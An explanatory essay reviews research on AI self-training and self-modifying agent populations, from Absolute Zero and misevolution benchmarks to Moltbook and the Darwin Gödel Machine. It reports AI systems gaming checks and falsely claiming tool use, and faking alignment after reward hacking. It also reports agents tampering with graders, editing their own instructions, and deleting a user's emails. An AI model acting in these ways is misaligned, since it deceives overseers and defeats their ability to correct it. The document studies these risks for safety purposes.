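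So people and their writing still strongly influence what counts as success, because the judge's standard for a well-extinguished campfire comes from human data. Reward models similarly keep some of the biases of the language models they are made from. Such a judge can reward things that no formula covers, which is an advantage over step counts. But it can also be wrong, and an adversary that searched for high regret under its scores would tend to find levels where those scores were too high, since an undeserved 90 would be treated as a return the agent should have achieved.

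The instructions to the task-setting model are another human choice. The team told it to concentrate on skills that advance the game, such as gathering, crafting and building, and *SIMA 2* notes that changing this prompt readily changes the mix of tasks. Someone could as easily ask for tasks that involve helping other players. That would take far less work than filtering a pretraining set, but how it would affect the agent's goals is unknown, because the tests measured how well SIMA 2 carried out tasks given by a person or a model, not what it would do without a task.

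## Language models trained on tasks they write themselves

SIMA 2 practised on tasks that one Gemini model set and another scored. In Absolute Zero, a single language model sets the tasks and solves them, and a Python interpreter scores the answers. Zhao and colleagues designed it to find out whether a model could get better at reasoning without anyone choosing its tasks. It is also useful for studying control, because the model starts with habits from earlier training, including some reluctance to help with crimes. Researchers can test those habits before and after the model trains on its own tasks.

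### How Absolute Zero works

Every task involves a program, an input and the program's output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one, so that the input 3 gives the output 7. In a deduction task, the model gets the program and the input 3 and has to predict the output 7. In an abduction task, it gets the program and the output 7 and has to find an input that produces it. In an induction task, it gets a few input-output pairs and a short description and has to write the program, which is then tested in Python on further examples.

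In each round, the model first acts as the proposer. For a deduction or abduction task, its prompt contains a few of its own earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different, and it responds with a program and an input. The system runs the program twice in Python and rejects it if it crashes, uses a forbidden package or returns different outputs. Otherwise the system records Python's output as the correct one, so nobody has to write an answer key. The same model then acts as the solver. It scores 1 for a correct answer, -0.5 for a wrong one and -1 for one in the wrong format.

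The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. If $\bar r$ is the share of attempts that succeed, a valid task earns

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the solver makes eight attempts at a task. If none succeeds, the task may be impossible, and the proposer's reward is 0. If two succeed, the reward is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. If all eight succeed, the task was too easy, and the reward is 0.

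The proposer's reward is highest, at 0.875, when the solver succeeds only once, but a task that hard will often produce no successes at all. If the solver's true chance of success is $q$, the proposer's expected reward is $(1-q)-(1-q)^8$, which is highest when $q$ is about 0.26. As the solver improves, the proposer has to write harder tasks, much as PAIRED's adversary has to build harder levels.

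The formula doesn't measure whether a task teaches the solver anything. For example, the proposer could write a program that scrambles its input with pointless arithmetic and returns the remainder after division by four. A solver that couldn't follow the arithmetic would guess and be right about a quarter of the time. The proposer would then earn close to the highest expected reward, although the solver learned nothing.

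The method raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model on mathematics tests from 23.9 to 39.1, although the model had practised only on programs. Its combined score for mathematics and coding was 1.8 points higher than that of the best earlier model of its kind, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems. In a separate test with the general 7-billion-parameter model, training it only to solve tasks, while prompting it to propose them, gave 5.6 of the 7 points that the full method gained.

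The best-known safety finding from Absolute Zero is the "uh-oh moment". While working on a problem, a model trained from Llama-3.1-8B wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues say they saw several worrying passages from this model and call for more research. But this evidence is anecdotal and comes from occasional outputs of one model, and they don't say how often Llama-3.1-8B writes such things without Absolute Zero training. The passages may come from its pretraining on human text, which presumably included plenty of science fiction.

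### Safety scores before and after self-training

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured the change more systematically in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They took four Absolute Zero models released by Zhao and colleagues and compared each with the Qwen2.5 model it started from. Three of the tests contain many kinds of harmful requests: 400 in HarmBench, 300 in HEx-PHI and about 21,300 in SALAD-Bench. A judge model decides whether each answer is safe. RedCode-Gen contains 160 requests for malicious software and is scored by the share the model refuses.

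| Starting model | HarmBench, safe answers | HEx-PHI, safe answers | SALAD-Bench, safe answers | RedCode-Gen, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion parameters | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | Not tested |
| General, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | Not tested |
| Coding, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
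| Coding, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

All 14 scores fell, even though the self-written tasks contained nothing overtly harmful. Some of the drops are small, such as the first model's on HarmBench, which amounts to 18 requests out of 400. Each model was trained only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. The consistency of the drops across models and tests is more convincing than any single score.

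Refusals of malware requests probably collapsed because of how Absolute Zero trains the model. It gives the model thousands of coding problems and penalises it whenever it fails to produce a usable answer, so refusing is always penalised. A model that has learned to answer every coding question may keep answering when the question is about ransomware. RedCode-Gen also counts any code as a failure to refuse, even code that doesn't work.

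Shao and colleagues repeated the training on the two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every ten steps to see when safety declined. It fell gradually over the run. A short round of safety training afterwards raised the general model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, slightly below its original score.

SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising tasks that another model generates to suit its current ability, had the same problem as Absolute Zero. After self-training, it completed something unsafe in 55.3% of 140 risky cases, up from 39.5%. It also clicked on phishing websites, which it had avoided before the training.

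### Whether the self-written tasks were the cause

Refusal rates don't measure goals, because a model can explain how to pick a lock without wanting anyone to be burgled, and these tests mostly cover one reply to one request. Refusing to help with harm is closer to a value, though a limited one. The results show that models can lose this disposition while training on harmless problems, but not that any model acquired a new goal in its place.

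Self-training can weaken refusals even in models that have had proper safety training. The Absolute Zero models started as base models, which had not yet been thoroughly trained to refuse, so their scores may reflect weak habits that any training would disturb. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, largely answer this objection by starting from three small but finished chat models, with between 1 and 4 billion parameters. These models refused 96–99% of 520 harmful requests at first, but only about 70–75% after 500 steps of either Absolute Zero or EVOL-RL, a method for self-training in mathematics. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps.

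Liu, Fu and Ho also found a way to limit the loss. They used an auxiliary network to break the model's internal activity into separate features and picked out the fewer than 2% that contributed most to refusals. They then changed what training maximises to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{self-training}}-\lambda\sum_{k\in S}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_k^{\,0}\parallel f_k\big),$$

where $S$ is the chosen set of features, $f_k^{\,0}$ is the activity of feature $k$ in the original model, $f_k$ is its activity now and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. This preserved more refusals than adding a reward for safe answers, and it cost less computation. The idea resembles the human anchor in Diplomacy and driving, except that it fixes part of the network's internal activity instead of its actions. It protects only the dispositions that developers thought to look for, and a model could drift in other ways while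 its refusals stayed intact.

The hardest objection to answer is that further training of almost any kind can erode refusals. The models that Minder and colleagues trained on chemistry became much easier to jailbreak, although the models hadn't written the training examples. A fair test would train two copies of one model by the same method for the same number of steps, one on tasks it wrote and the other on similar tasks that people wrote. None of the studies described here ran this test.

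In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) come closest to such a control. They studied reinforcement learning on existing mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program can check. Several of their models started from the Qwen2.5 family, including the general 7-billion-parameter model that Absolute Zero also used. They report that reinforcement learning improved the models' reasoning while maintaining or improving their safety on five sets of harmful requests.

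They also offer a theoretical reason. In the ideal case, this kind of training only reweights the answers that the original model might have given. Let $s$ be the chance that a given type of answer is safe and $g$ the chance that it earns the reward. The change in the share of safe answers is then at most

$$\frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(s,w)|}{\mathbb{E}[w]},\qquad w=e^{g/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets the penalty for departing from the original model. If safety and success are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. A request for a bomb recipe, for instance, has no mathematical answer to reward, so all replies to it keep their old weights. The weakness is that the formula treats each prompt separately. A real network answers mathematics questions and bomb questions with the same parameters, so training on one can change its replies to the other. The theorem leaves out the very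 effect that Shao and colleagues seem to have found.

Safety held with human-chosen problems and fell without them, but the two sets of experiments differ in too many other ways to show that self-written tasks contributed to the fall. Cho and colleagues stopped training early and penalised departures from the original model, while Zhao and colleagues' stated objective for Absolute Zero has no such penalty. The tests and judges also differed. Either the penalty or the early stopping could explain the difference in safety, and a developer could add both to Absolute Zero without choosing any tasks.

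### Agents that rewrite their own notes

An agent's behaviour can also change without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues had SE-Agent, a coding agent they built on the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder, work on 50 real software problems for three rounds and write down strategies that had helped. They then gave the model these notes along with the requests for malicious software. Refusals fell from 159 of 160 requests (99.4%) to 87 (54.4%). Successful attacks rose from 1 to 33, and in the other 40 cases the model neither refused nor produced what the benchmark counts as a successful attack.

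The prompt's instructions changed along with the notes. The original prompt described the model only as a helpful coding assistant, while the new one added that it could learn from successful engineering work and use the strategies to complete its task. That instruction, or simply the length of the new prompt, might account for some of the drop. Testing a prompt with irrelevant notes of the same length would have helped to separate these explanations. Refusals recovered to 66.9% when Shao and colleagues told the model to treat its memories as references and not rules, so the wording evidently matters. The software problems were also real ones from an existing benchmark, and the agent wrote only the lessons it drew from them.

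In another experiment, a simulated customer-service agent kept a record of its actions and the ratings they received. It behaved well for about 50 rounds, then got a high rating for giving a refund to someone who had no good claim to one. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, and it came to offer refunds regardless of what the customer asked. The feedback contributed to this as much as the memory did. The paper's appendix includes instructions for a simulated customer who gives a high score only if a sales representative lies about a drone, and an agent could learn to lie from such ratings.

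In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) criticise this earlier work for comparing average safety before and after without tracing individual failures to what the agent learned. A failure might come from chance or from something else in the set-up. Their benchmark gives an agent a workspace of 89 files about a fictional person's emails, calendar, health and money. The agent works through five tasks and can edit one part of itself as it does so (its standing instructions, memory procedures or tools). The editing then stops, and the agent takes five safety tests alongside a copy that never edited itself. The benchmark has 48 such sequences, and every test has a safe solution.

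An agent preparing for a medical appointment, for example, might learn to combine the calendar entry, the insurance record and the relevant emails. That helps with the appointment, but the agent would disclose far too much if it did the same when replying to an employer. This can happen without anyone attacking the agent, because each earlier task looks harmless.

The researchers ran the benchmark with Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. The agents that edited themselves completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for their unedited copies. They also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the copies failed none.

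The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because an automated search had rewritten the tasks to find cases where the self-editing agent failed and its copy stayed safe. This selection largely guaranteed the result. Across all 3,435 attempts made during the search, which is a fairer comparison, the self-editing agents failed 32% of the time and the copies 24%. The headline figures leave out the 242 cases in which only the unedited copy failed. The difference of 8 percentage points is statistically solid, but it may overstate the difference in ordinary use, since the search was designed to find tasks that the self-editing agents would fail.

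Das and colleagues make a good case that self-editing can cause failures, but how often it usually does so remains uncertain. Their design lets them attribute a failure to the editing process as a whole. To prove that a single note caused it, they would need to compare the agent with one that differed only in that note, which they leave to later work.

Such edits are at least easier to inspect than changes to weights. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only when the caller asked it to. A developer who read the code could quickly find and fix the fault, but nobody can delete the step that made an Absolute Zero model less cautious. Reading the agent's reasoning also helps. A monitor that did this for Kimi K2.5 stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It performed worst on faulty tools, catching only 55% of the harmful outputs, because the agent's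 reasoning could seem harmless even when the tool caused the harm.

### Self-play that rewards safety

The experiments where self-training made models less safe rewarded them for solving problems, finishing tasks or pleasing customers. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a self-play method that rewards safety instead. One language model plays both an attacker and a defender. The attacker disguises a plain request, and the defender replies. A judge model then decides whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the defender refused.

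The defender earns points for harmless replies, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker earns points when the defender gets these wrong. Half of the starting requests are harmless, because otherwise the defender could win by refusing everything. The model writes the attacks it trains against, but human choices remain in the reward, the judge and the 26,000 starting requests. Those requests come from an existing collection, so the method still uses outside data.

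The researchers also trained a defender on fixed attacks with the same kind of safety reward, which lets readers compare the effect of the reward with the effect of who wrote the attacks. The table gives results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model. The researchers also trained both versions on ordinary conversations to keep them useful.

| Training | Disguised attacks that succeeded (WildJailbreak) | Direct harmful requests that succeeded (HarmBench) | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) |
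|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 74.2% | 5.6% | 95.6% |
| Safety reward, fixed attacks | 50.5% | 1.1% | 96.9% |
| Safety reward, attacks written by the model | 37.2% | 1.0% | 96.3% |

With fixed attacks, the safety reward cut the success rate of disguised attacks by about 24 percentage points, and letting the model write its own attacks cut it by another 13. On direct requests, it made almost no difference whether the attacks were fixed or self-written. When the researchers left out the ordinary conversations, self-written attacks helped more, reducing the success rate from 51.4% to 27.2%. So who writes the tasks can matter a good deal, but in these experiments self-play strengthened the effect of the reward.

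Absolute Zero and Self-RedTeam both train language models on material the models write themselves, but safety changed in opposite directions. This is good evidence that self-written tasks don't inevitably make a model less safe, and that the reward largely determines whether safety improves or declines. The comparison isn't controlled, because Absolute Zero trains models on programming and Self-RedTeam trains them to resist attacks. Self-RedTeam's safety scores measure refusals and harmful answers, much like the tests Shao and colleagues used, so they are no better evidence about goals than the misevolution results.

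The attacker also needs a defender that keeps learning. When the researchers trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Once an attacker finds a reliable tactic, training doesn't push it to find another until the defender learns to resist the first.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that if this game reaches an equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe. The defender can always refuse, which by assumption scores zero. If some prompt led to a reply that scored below zero, the attacker would use that prompt and the defender would do better by refusing it, so the game wouldn't be at equilibrium. But "safe" here means only that the judge scores the reply at zero or above, so the theorem doesn't rule out harm that the judge misses. Real training also stops well short of equilibrium,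 as the 37.2% shows.

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has a similar design but also trains the judge. Training started from 200 harmful requests and nine ways of disguising them. The defender gets −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for a reply that is both safe and helpful. After ten rounds, the success rate of attacks on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on one benchmark and from 13.9% to 4.4% on another. The model's reasoning ability barely changed.

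Because the judge keeps learning, it can get better at judging the new attacks that the attacker invents, but its standard of safety can also shift during training. Tan and colleagues try to keep the standard steady by having several other models vote on the labels that the judge learns from. People still influence the standard through the text those models learned from, but less directly than in Self-RedTeam.

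### When the model learns to cheat its reward

A reward can steer a model toward good behaviour only if the model can't earn it more easily another way. Coding tasks often contain loopholes, such as a test that a program can pass without doing the work. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what happens when a model learns to use such loopholes. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the cheating worked.

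The model learned to cheat on those tasks, and it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. For example, it sabotaged work on AI safety and pretended to share its developers' aims. This comes closer to a change of goals than a lower refusal rate does, because the misbehaviour appeared across different situations. It resembles the emergent misalignment that follows training on insecure code, but here the model learned the bad behaviour through reward, without bad examples to imitate.

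When the training instructions allowed cheating in this setting, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The persona selection model can explain this the same way it explains the insecure-code experiments, since cheating with permission doesn't suggest a dishonest character. If that is right, developers can change what a model learns from a reward without changing the reward itself.

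People built the coding tasks in that study, so human-chosen tasks clearly do not protect against this kind of failure. Self-written tasks might make it harder to notice, because a model can produce far more of them than anyone will read. Absolute Zero's solver has few opportunities to cheat, since Python computes the correct output independently. Its proposer has more, as the scrambled arithmetic example suggests. Nobody knows whether a model that learned to collect reward this way would also become less honest elsewhere, and it might not treat writing a useless puzzle as cheating.

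The risk is likely to grow as the method spreads to subjects where answers are harder to check. *R-Zero* applied data-free self-training to mathematical reasoning in 2025, and *G-Zero* (2026) extends it to open-ended generation. Running code can't verify the quality of an essay, so the reward has to come from a source that is easier to exploit. Developers could read a random sample of the tasks and the highest-scoring answers. This would take far less work than writing the tasks and might let them spot a loophole before the model had trained on it for long.

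## Agent populations that change without outside human input

TriPlay-RL relies on outside models to keep its judge's standard of safety steady. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) claim that without outside correction, no group of AI agents can keep improving by learning from its own members and also stay as safe as it was at the start.

### How isolated agents could lose human values

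In this argument, safety is measured as a distance between two distributions of text. Let $\pi^*$ give every possible text the probability it would have under ideal human standards, and let $P_t$ be the distribution of text that the agents learn from in round $t$. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\parallel P_t)$, the same kind of measure used to keep Diplomacy agents close to human play. It is large when the agents rarely produce text that human standards call for. Nobody can write $\pi^*$ down, so it serves only as a reference point.

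In each round, the agents produce $N$ samples of text, perhaps filter them by their own standards, and train to imitate what is left. The group is isolated if its next state depends on human values only through its current state. A standard result, the data-processing inequality, then gives

$$I(\pi^*;\Theta_{t+1})\le I(\pi^*;\Theta_t),$$

where $\Theta_t$ stands for the parameters of all the agents and $I$ for the information they carry about human values. In the same way, a photocopy of a photocopy can't recover a detail that the first copy lost.

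The next step explains how the agents might lose such details. If a set of safe behaviours $A$ has probability $P_t(A)$, all $N$ samples miss it with probability

$$(1-P_t(A))^N\le e^{-N P_t(A)}.$$

Suppose the agents mention a rare drug interaction in one answer out of 10,000, and each round uses 10,000 samples. The chance that no sample mentions it is 37%. If they mentioned it in one answer out of 1,000, the chance would be about one in 22,000.

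Wang and colleagues then assume that when the samples contain neither a behaviour nor anything like it, training makes that behaviour rarer on average. The next round is even more likely to miss it. The lost probability goes either to unsafe text or to a narrower range of safe text, and both increase the distance from $\pi^*$.

### Gaps in the proof

Under the inequality, the information can't increase, but it could stay the same. The inequality also doesn't directly limit how agents act. As Byrnes argues, an agent can know exactly what people value and act against it.

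The sampling step applies only after some safe behaviour has become about as rare as one in $N$, and the proof doesn't show that this must happen. The final corollary is therefore that isolated groups "typically" drift, which is much weaker than the claim that safety and isolation are incompatible.

The assumption about missed behaviours applies only to rounds whose sample misses them. In the simplest case, where a model exactly copies the frequencies in its sample, the drug warning disappears in 37% of rounds and becomes more common on average in the others, so its expected frequency doesn't change. But a warning that disappears can't come back, and over many rounds the model could lose one rare behaviour after another. An isolated group could plausibly get worse this way. How fast this happens in a real network depends on how much training on common behaviours also preserves rare ones.

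The distance measure can also rise simply because the agents' answers have become more repetitive. Suppose human standards call for two safe answers equally often. One system gives the first answer 99% of the time and the second 1% of the time, so its distance is 1.61. Another gives each safe answer 45% of the time and a harmful one 10% of the time, so its distance is 0.11. The second system has the smaller distance, although it is the only one that ever does harm.

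One remedy that Wang and colleagues propose weakens their claim that isolation by itself makes drift unavoidable. They suggest periodically comparing the agents with the original model and rolling them back if they have drifted too far. This could be done with a saved copy of that model and no new human input, though the comparison might be unreliable when the agents produced something unlike the model's training data.

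### Tests on two closed systems

Wang and colleagues also ran two small systems for 20 rounds each, using the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. In the first, one agent wrote questions, another answered them, and both learned by reinforcement learning. In the second, agents discussed a topic and stored summaries in memory.

In the reinforcement-learning system, jailbreaks based on 50 harmful requests succeeded more often in later rounds, and the average harmfulness of the replies rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. Accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell. In the memory system, resistance to jailbreaks declined more slowly but truthfulness declined faster, perhaps because the summaries passed on errors.

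These results agree with the loss of refusals in Absolute Zero models, but they can't show that isolation was responsible, because the researchers report no matching run in which people kept correcting the agents. Neither system closely matches the setting of the proof, which concerns agents that imitate samples of their own output.

### What happened on Moltbook

The larger example is Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that gives a language model a memory, tools and a schedule. Wang and colleagues treat the forum as a closed society and describe several failures. Some agents joined an invented lobster religion called Crustafarianism and wrote doctrine for it. Others applauded a call for AI to break free of human control, or added detail to a plan for destroying civilisation. One agent responded to an incitement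 to overthrow humanity by repeatedly posting the same bland praise for its "architecture".

These are selected cases, and there is no count of how often agents objected to or ignored such posts. The agents that joined an absurd religion may also have understood it as a joke. Posting on Moltbook can change what agents read and remember, but it doesn't by itself change the models' weights.

The bigger problem is that people were steering many of the agents. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure this from the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents normally wake at fixed intervals of four hours or more, while a person can prompt an agent at any time. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours, typically within half an hour of schedule, scores about 0.125.

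Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts up to 10 February, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li classifies as autonomous. Another 54.8% scored above 1, which he takes as a sign of human prompting, and the rest fell in between. He also traced six themes that made headlines.

| Theme | Timing of the first account to post it | Fall in its share of content after the forum restarted |
|---|---|---|
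| AI consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold |
| Stories about "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold |

The restart followed a security breach, after which every agent had to log in again. Li concludes that people were behind most of the themes, because none began with a clearly autonomous account and all became rarer when owners had to reconnect their agents. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because only four of the first accounts could be classified, and four accounts picked at random would include no clearly autonomous one about half the time. "My human" stories also became much rarer, even though Li attributes them to suggestions in the forum's own instructions.

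The main check on the timing method is also weak. Li reports that human-prompted agents came back first after the restart, but elsewhere attributes a burst of regular posting in the same days to scheduled agents coming back first. The individual percentages therefore deserve little trust.

Li also cites evidence of human involvement that doesn't depend on timing. Security researchers found that about 17,000 people owned the forum's claimed 1.5 million agents, and journalists found that people could post as any agent. WinWard, the account that called for AI to break free, was one of four accounts that produced about a third of the comments Li collected. They posted nearly all of these comments on one day, often within seconds of each other.

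Even an agent that keeps perfectly to its schedule follows its owner's instructions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes files in which people set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) found through interviews that users chose the material, direction and limits but left individual posts to the agent. Moltbook was therefore not isolated, so its failures can't confirm a theorem about isolated groups. They may show that continuing human input doesn't keep agents safe when some of the people want them to misbehave.

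Some OpenClaw agents come closer to changing by themselves, because they can edit the file that defines their personality. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports earlier findings that agents' behaviour depends mostly on this file and very little on social feedback, and that some agents with permission to edit the file became hostile. Sheth and colleagues mention one agent that reportedly scheduled a nightly job to add instructions to its own file, and people noticed the change two weeks later.

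### Which agents win after human control ends

A population's values can also change when no individual agent changes, because some agents multiply faster than others. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems whose tendency to help people is fixed and inherited. A helpful copy uses a fraction $c$ of its resources for a service to humans, while a self-directed copy uses everything to make more copies. As long as people control which systems get deployed, they can hold back the self-directed ones.

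Suppose that control ends, people stop favouring either type, and nothing else disturbs growth. If self-directed copies multiply by $m$ in each cycle of training and deployment, helpful ones multiply by $m(1-c)$. After $k$ cycles, the ratio of helpful copies $A$ to self-directed copies $S$ is

$$\frac{A_k}{S_k}=\frac{A_0}{S_0}(1-c)^k.$$

If helping uses 5% of resources and the population starts with 99 helpful copies for each self-directed one, 88% of the copies are still helpful after 50 cycles. The two types are about equally common after 90 cycles, and 4% of the copies are helpful after 150. Lo and Zhao assume a cycle lasts between three months and a year, so the two types would become equally common after about 22 to 90 years.

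A population that starts with no self-directed copies stays entirely helpful, because selection changes how common existing types are but can't produce a new one. Making self-directed copies rare at the start is much less effective than excluding them. If there is one for every million helpful copies, the two types become equally common after about 270 cycles instead of about 90.

The full model adds failures that affect all copies of a system at once, such as a fault in shared software. If people mainly repair the copies that helped them, helpfulness works as a kind of insurance, and selection can favour a mixture of the two types of behaviour. The favoured share of helpful actions is one half when the chance of failure is 5% per cycle, helping carries a 10% penalty, repairs are perfectly accurate and the AI cannot repair itself. Helpfulness becomes less valuable as insurance when AI systems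 learn to repair themselves. With a 2% chance of failure, selection favours no helpfulness once their own repair capacity reaches about a fifth of what humans provide.

Punishing unhelpful systems can also backfire. In one of the paper's examples, helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, pretending to help reduces it by 15%, and human evaluators misjudge one system in ten. A penalty that cuts growth by 10% is too weak to stop self-directed systems from growing fastest. With a 30% penalty, helpful systems grow fastest. With a 90% penalty, pretenders do, because the evaluators sometimes punish helpful systems by mistake but never catch a pretender. Ofria's digital organisms evolved a similar way to get past his test.

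Lo and Zhao also cite a case from a 2026 capability evaluation at OpenAI. Roughly 1,200 agents put much of their activity into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in breaking into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The model's numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how much a system loses by being helpful or how likely a shared failure is. The model also assumes that systems inherit tendencies unchanged, whereas developers retrain systems and companies choose among them for many reasons. Its most general result, which depends on few of those numbers, is that human control can decide which types start out common, but once control ends, the outcome depends on which types are present and which of them grow fastest.

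### Why a passed test can go out of date

Selection can be slow enough to mislead someone who tests a population early. In simulations by Lo and Zhao, the share of helpful actions averaged at least 87% over the first 50 cycles without control, although it was heading for a level between 20% and 48%. A test during those cycles would probably have found the population mostly helpful.

Sheth and colleagues state the general problem formally. Let $M_t$ be what an observer knows at time $t$, and $h(X)$ the harm done by an artifact $X$. The observer's estimate of the risk is

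$$R_t(X)=\mathbb{E}[h(X)\mid M_t].$$

A certificate of safety fails if, for some limit $\epsilon$ and some times $t<t'<t^*$,

$$R_t(X_{t'})\le\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad R_t(X_{t^*})>\epsilon.$$

The earlier artifact is acceptable and a later one isn't. A matching condition for alignment uses a measure of departure from human values instead of harm.

Sheth and colleagues say that the alignment version of this claim doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone, because it also needs a notion of human values. Adding that notion isn't enough either, since a system can keep producing novelty without harming anyone, as AlphaGo did with its surprising moves. To conclude that a certificate must eventually fail, one has to assume that some later novelties will be harmful, which depends on what the system can do and where people use it.

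The formula is also limited to cases where the observer can already tell that the later artifact is too risky, because both estimates use what the observer knows at time $t$. Harm that nobody expected is more worrying, and capturing it would require comparing the estimate with the harm that actually occurs.

The practical advice still holds for a system that isn't open-ended, as long as it can change after a test in ways that affect its safety, because the test covers only the version that was tested. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that a user had told to ask before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software condensed it and dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting the user's emails. The agent's weights, and probably its values, had not changed.

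### Agents that rewrite their own code

In Lo and Zhao's model, a missing type stays missing until something introduces it. Agents that edit themselves can introduce new types continually. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a population of such agents for coding. Each agent combines a language model, whose weights never change, with code that determines its tools and working methods.

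The population starts with one simple agent. In each round, the system picks a parent, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads the records of its failures, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The system tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to an archive if it runs and can still edit code. Weak agents stay in the archive because a later improvement may build on one of them.

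After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, up from 20% for the first agent. Versions of the method that always used the original agent to make the changes, or always built on the latest agent, did worse. The improvements also carried over to a different language model, raising its score from 19% to 59.5%.

Nobody approved the individual changes, but people chose the language model, the programming problems and the rules for picking parent agents, and the agents couldn't alter any of these. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of harmful behaviour, but they weren't testing the agents' values, and the agents worked on programming tasks in a sealed environment.

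A second experiment shows how such a population can go wrong. The agents sometimes claimed to have used a tool, such as a program that runs tests, when they hadn't. Zhang and colleagues used the system to try to evolve agents that didn't do this, scoring them with an automatic check that looked for certain marks in their records. One agent earned a perfect score after only two changes in its lineage. It had stopped writing the marks, against its instructions, so the check missed the false claims it was still making. Another agent actually reduced the false claims and scored 1.67 out of 2.

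The system favours high scorers as parents, so the cheating agent was more likely to have offspring than the honest one. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see it. They caught this case by examining the agent's code, which was possible because the archive records every change.

Newer systems have fewer fixed rules. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes successors, including one called Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. That rule could especially favor an agent with a flaw that helps its descendants score well.

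### How much human input would hold values steady

How much human data is needed depends on what is causing the values to change. If agents are forgetting rare behaviours because their samples miss them, a little may be enough. Ten human-chosen examples of a behaviour in every 10,000 would keep it from disappearing from the samples. In the chemistry training by Minder and colleagues, a small share of safety examples prevented most of the damage. But adding examples protects only the behaviours that developers thought to include, and the ones most at risk are rare and easy to overlook.

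If the cause is competition, the input has to be a lasting advantage for helpful systems. In the model by Lo and Zhao, selection favours full helpfulness when

$$(2s-1)B\ge c,$$

where $B$ is the reward that people give, as a share of a system's normal growth, and $s$ is the probability that they judge a system correctly. If helping costs 5% and people judge correctly 90% of the time, the reward must be at least 6.25%. If they are right only 60% of the time, it must be 25%. Better evaluation can therefore replace a great deal of spending. People may also stop paying for it, because those who do the evaluating bear the cost while everyone shares the benefit.

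How often people need to check depends on how fast the population can change. In the example with 99 helpful copies for each self-directed one, the helpful share takes 33 cycles to fall below 95% when helping uses 5% of a system's resources. When helping uses half, it takes three cycles. A yearly test might be enough in the first case but nearly useless in the second. Agents that rewrite themselves need to be checked after every change that could affect their conduct, since a single edit can produce a new type.

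The cheating agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine passed its check perfectly, so more checks of the same kind wouldn't have exposed it. The researchers needed a second source of evidence, one the agent hadn't learned to satisfy. Developers can also reduce the need for checking by limiting what agents may change, for example by making the file that defines an agent's personality read-only.

These estimates come from simple models and single incidents. None of the studies varied the amount of human input while keeping everything else the same. A direct test would run several copies of one population, each with 0%, 1% or 5% human-chosen data, and measure how far their behaviour drifted in situations the data didn't cover.
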